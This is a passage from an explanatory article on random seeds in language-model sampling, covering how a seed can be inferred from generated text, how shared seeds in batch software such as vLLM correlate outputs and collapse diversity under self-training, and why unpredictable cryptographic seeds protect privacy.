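At 32 bits of surprisal, one wrong seed remains on average. At 42 bits, the average falls to 0.001, so the true seed is almost always the only one left. The weather text has about 1.49 bits of surprisal per token and reaches 32 bits after 22 tokens, while a text as predictable as "The ball rolls down the hill" needs about 400 tokens. These lengths assume an exact copy of the text and exact knowledge of the probabilities, which depend on the model, its settings and the prompt.

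Mächtle and colleagues found in June 2026 that a few hundred tokens of unmarked text can be enough to identify a 32-bit seed.

A seed does not identify a person by itself, but it can reveal more if the software derives it from the time of day or an account number. If the software uses the same seed for several requests, the shared seed is evidence that the texts came from the same source.

*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) recovered the seeds of published AI-generated images and used them to reconstruct users' prompts more accurately. An image generator starts from random noise that affects the whole picture, so someone who knows the noise can better judge whether a guessed prompt fits. This result does not show that a text's seed would reveal its prompt as easily.

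### Texts that share a seed

Sometimes many texts share a seed by accident. vLLM, a program for running language models, chooses each token by an exponential race. If a user sets one seed for a batch of prompts, vLLM gives each prompt its own random number generator but starts them all in the same state. At each step, the random numbers then favor the same tokens in every text in the batch.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, calculate how much this luck matters. Let x be a token's exponential draw, where a small x is lucky. A token with probability p then wins with probability

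e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

A token with probability p = 0.1 and draw x = 0.01 is chosen 91 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. About one token in a hundred gets a draw that small. If such a token is moderately probable in several unrelated texts, it will tend to appear at the same place in all of them.

Each text is still a fair sample from the model, so the shared seed can be detected only by comparing texts. In shared-seed batches from five models, between 6 and 9 per cent of the texts opened with the same three words as another text in the batch, compared with at most 0.3 per cent when each text had its own seed.

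The effect can become much stronger when a model trains on its own output. Liu and Han had a model continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, kept 2,100 of the continuations and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The new model then wrote the next set, and they repeated this for three rounds. The table gives the percentage of four-word sequences that were distinct after the third round. At the start, it was at least 98 per cent in every case.

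| How the software set the seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all texts, the same in every round | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| One seed for all texts, changed each round | 95.5 | 98.1 |
| A seed for each text, the same in every round | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| A seed for each text, changed each round | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The collapse required a seed that was both shared and repeated. Training raised the probability of the words that the random draws had favored, so reusing the same draws selected those words in even more texts. Seven models from five families lost diversity this way, but not when each text had its own seed. The loss did not appear at a temperature of 0.7.

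Liu and Han compare the shared draws to a watermark without a key, which the model learns much as a student model learns a keyed watermark. The pattern can persist after the shared seed is removed. After three rounds with StableLM-2-1.6B, one phrase appeared in every text generated under the shared seed. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed again, 46 per cent of the texts still began with that phrase. They also found signs of a shared seed in data released with a peer-reviewed study that had trained Gemma-2-27B on its own output. In one round of that study, three quarters of the texts repeated nearly as often as copies within a single shared-seed batch.

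### Limits on replay and protection for seeds

Even someone who knows the seed may not be able to reproduce a text exactly. Computers round their results as they add numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change a model's probabilities. That order can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the software processes together. The difference usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on a different context. In Liu and Han's experiments, repeating a run with the same seed changed the final diversity figure by up to 1.7 percentage points, and moving to another group of machines changed it by up to 7.

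However, rounding differences do not reliably hide a seed. Liu and Han rebuilt the draws for two models' texts from the known seed, allowing one correction in each text where the predictions diverged. The rebuilt draws predicted 98 per cent of all tokens. They also predicted at least 97 per cent of the tokens that were not the model's most probable choice, compared with 4 per cent for draws from a different seed.

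Giving every request its own unpredictable seed provides stronger protection. Seeds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on would prevent the collapse that Liu and Han observed, but an outsider could guess them. Sampling software can instead take its seeds from the operating system, which already supplies unpredictable numbers for cryptography.

The seeds should also be longer. Searching for a 128-bit seed is as infeasible as searching for a 128-bit key, even though a 300-token text with the weather probabilities has about 450 bits of surprisal, enough in principle to identify the seed. The whole seed has to be unpredictable, since a program that stretches a 32-bit number to 128 bits still has only 4.3 billion starting points. The generator should be cryptographic, because with some ordinary generators, an observer who sees enough output can calculate the rest without searching for the seed. A provider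 that needs to reproduce an answer later, for example to investigate a fault, can store its seed privately.
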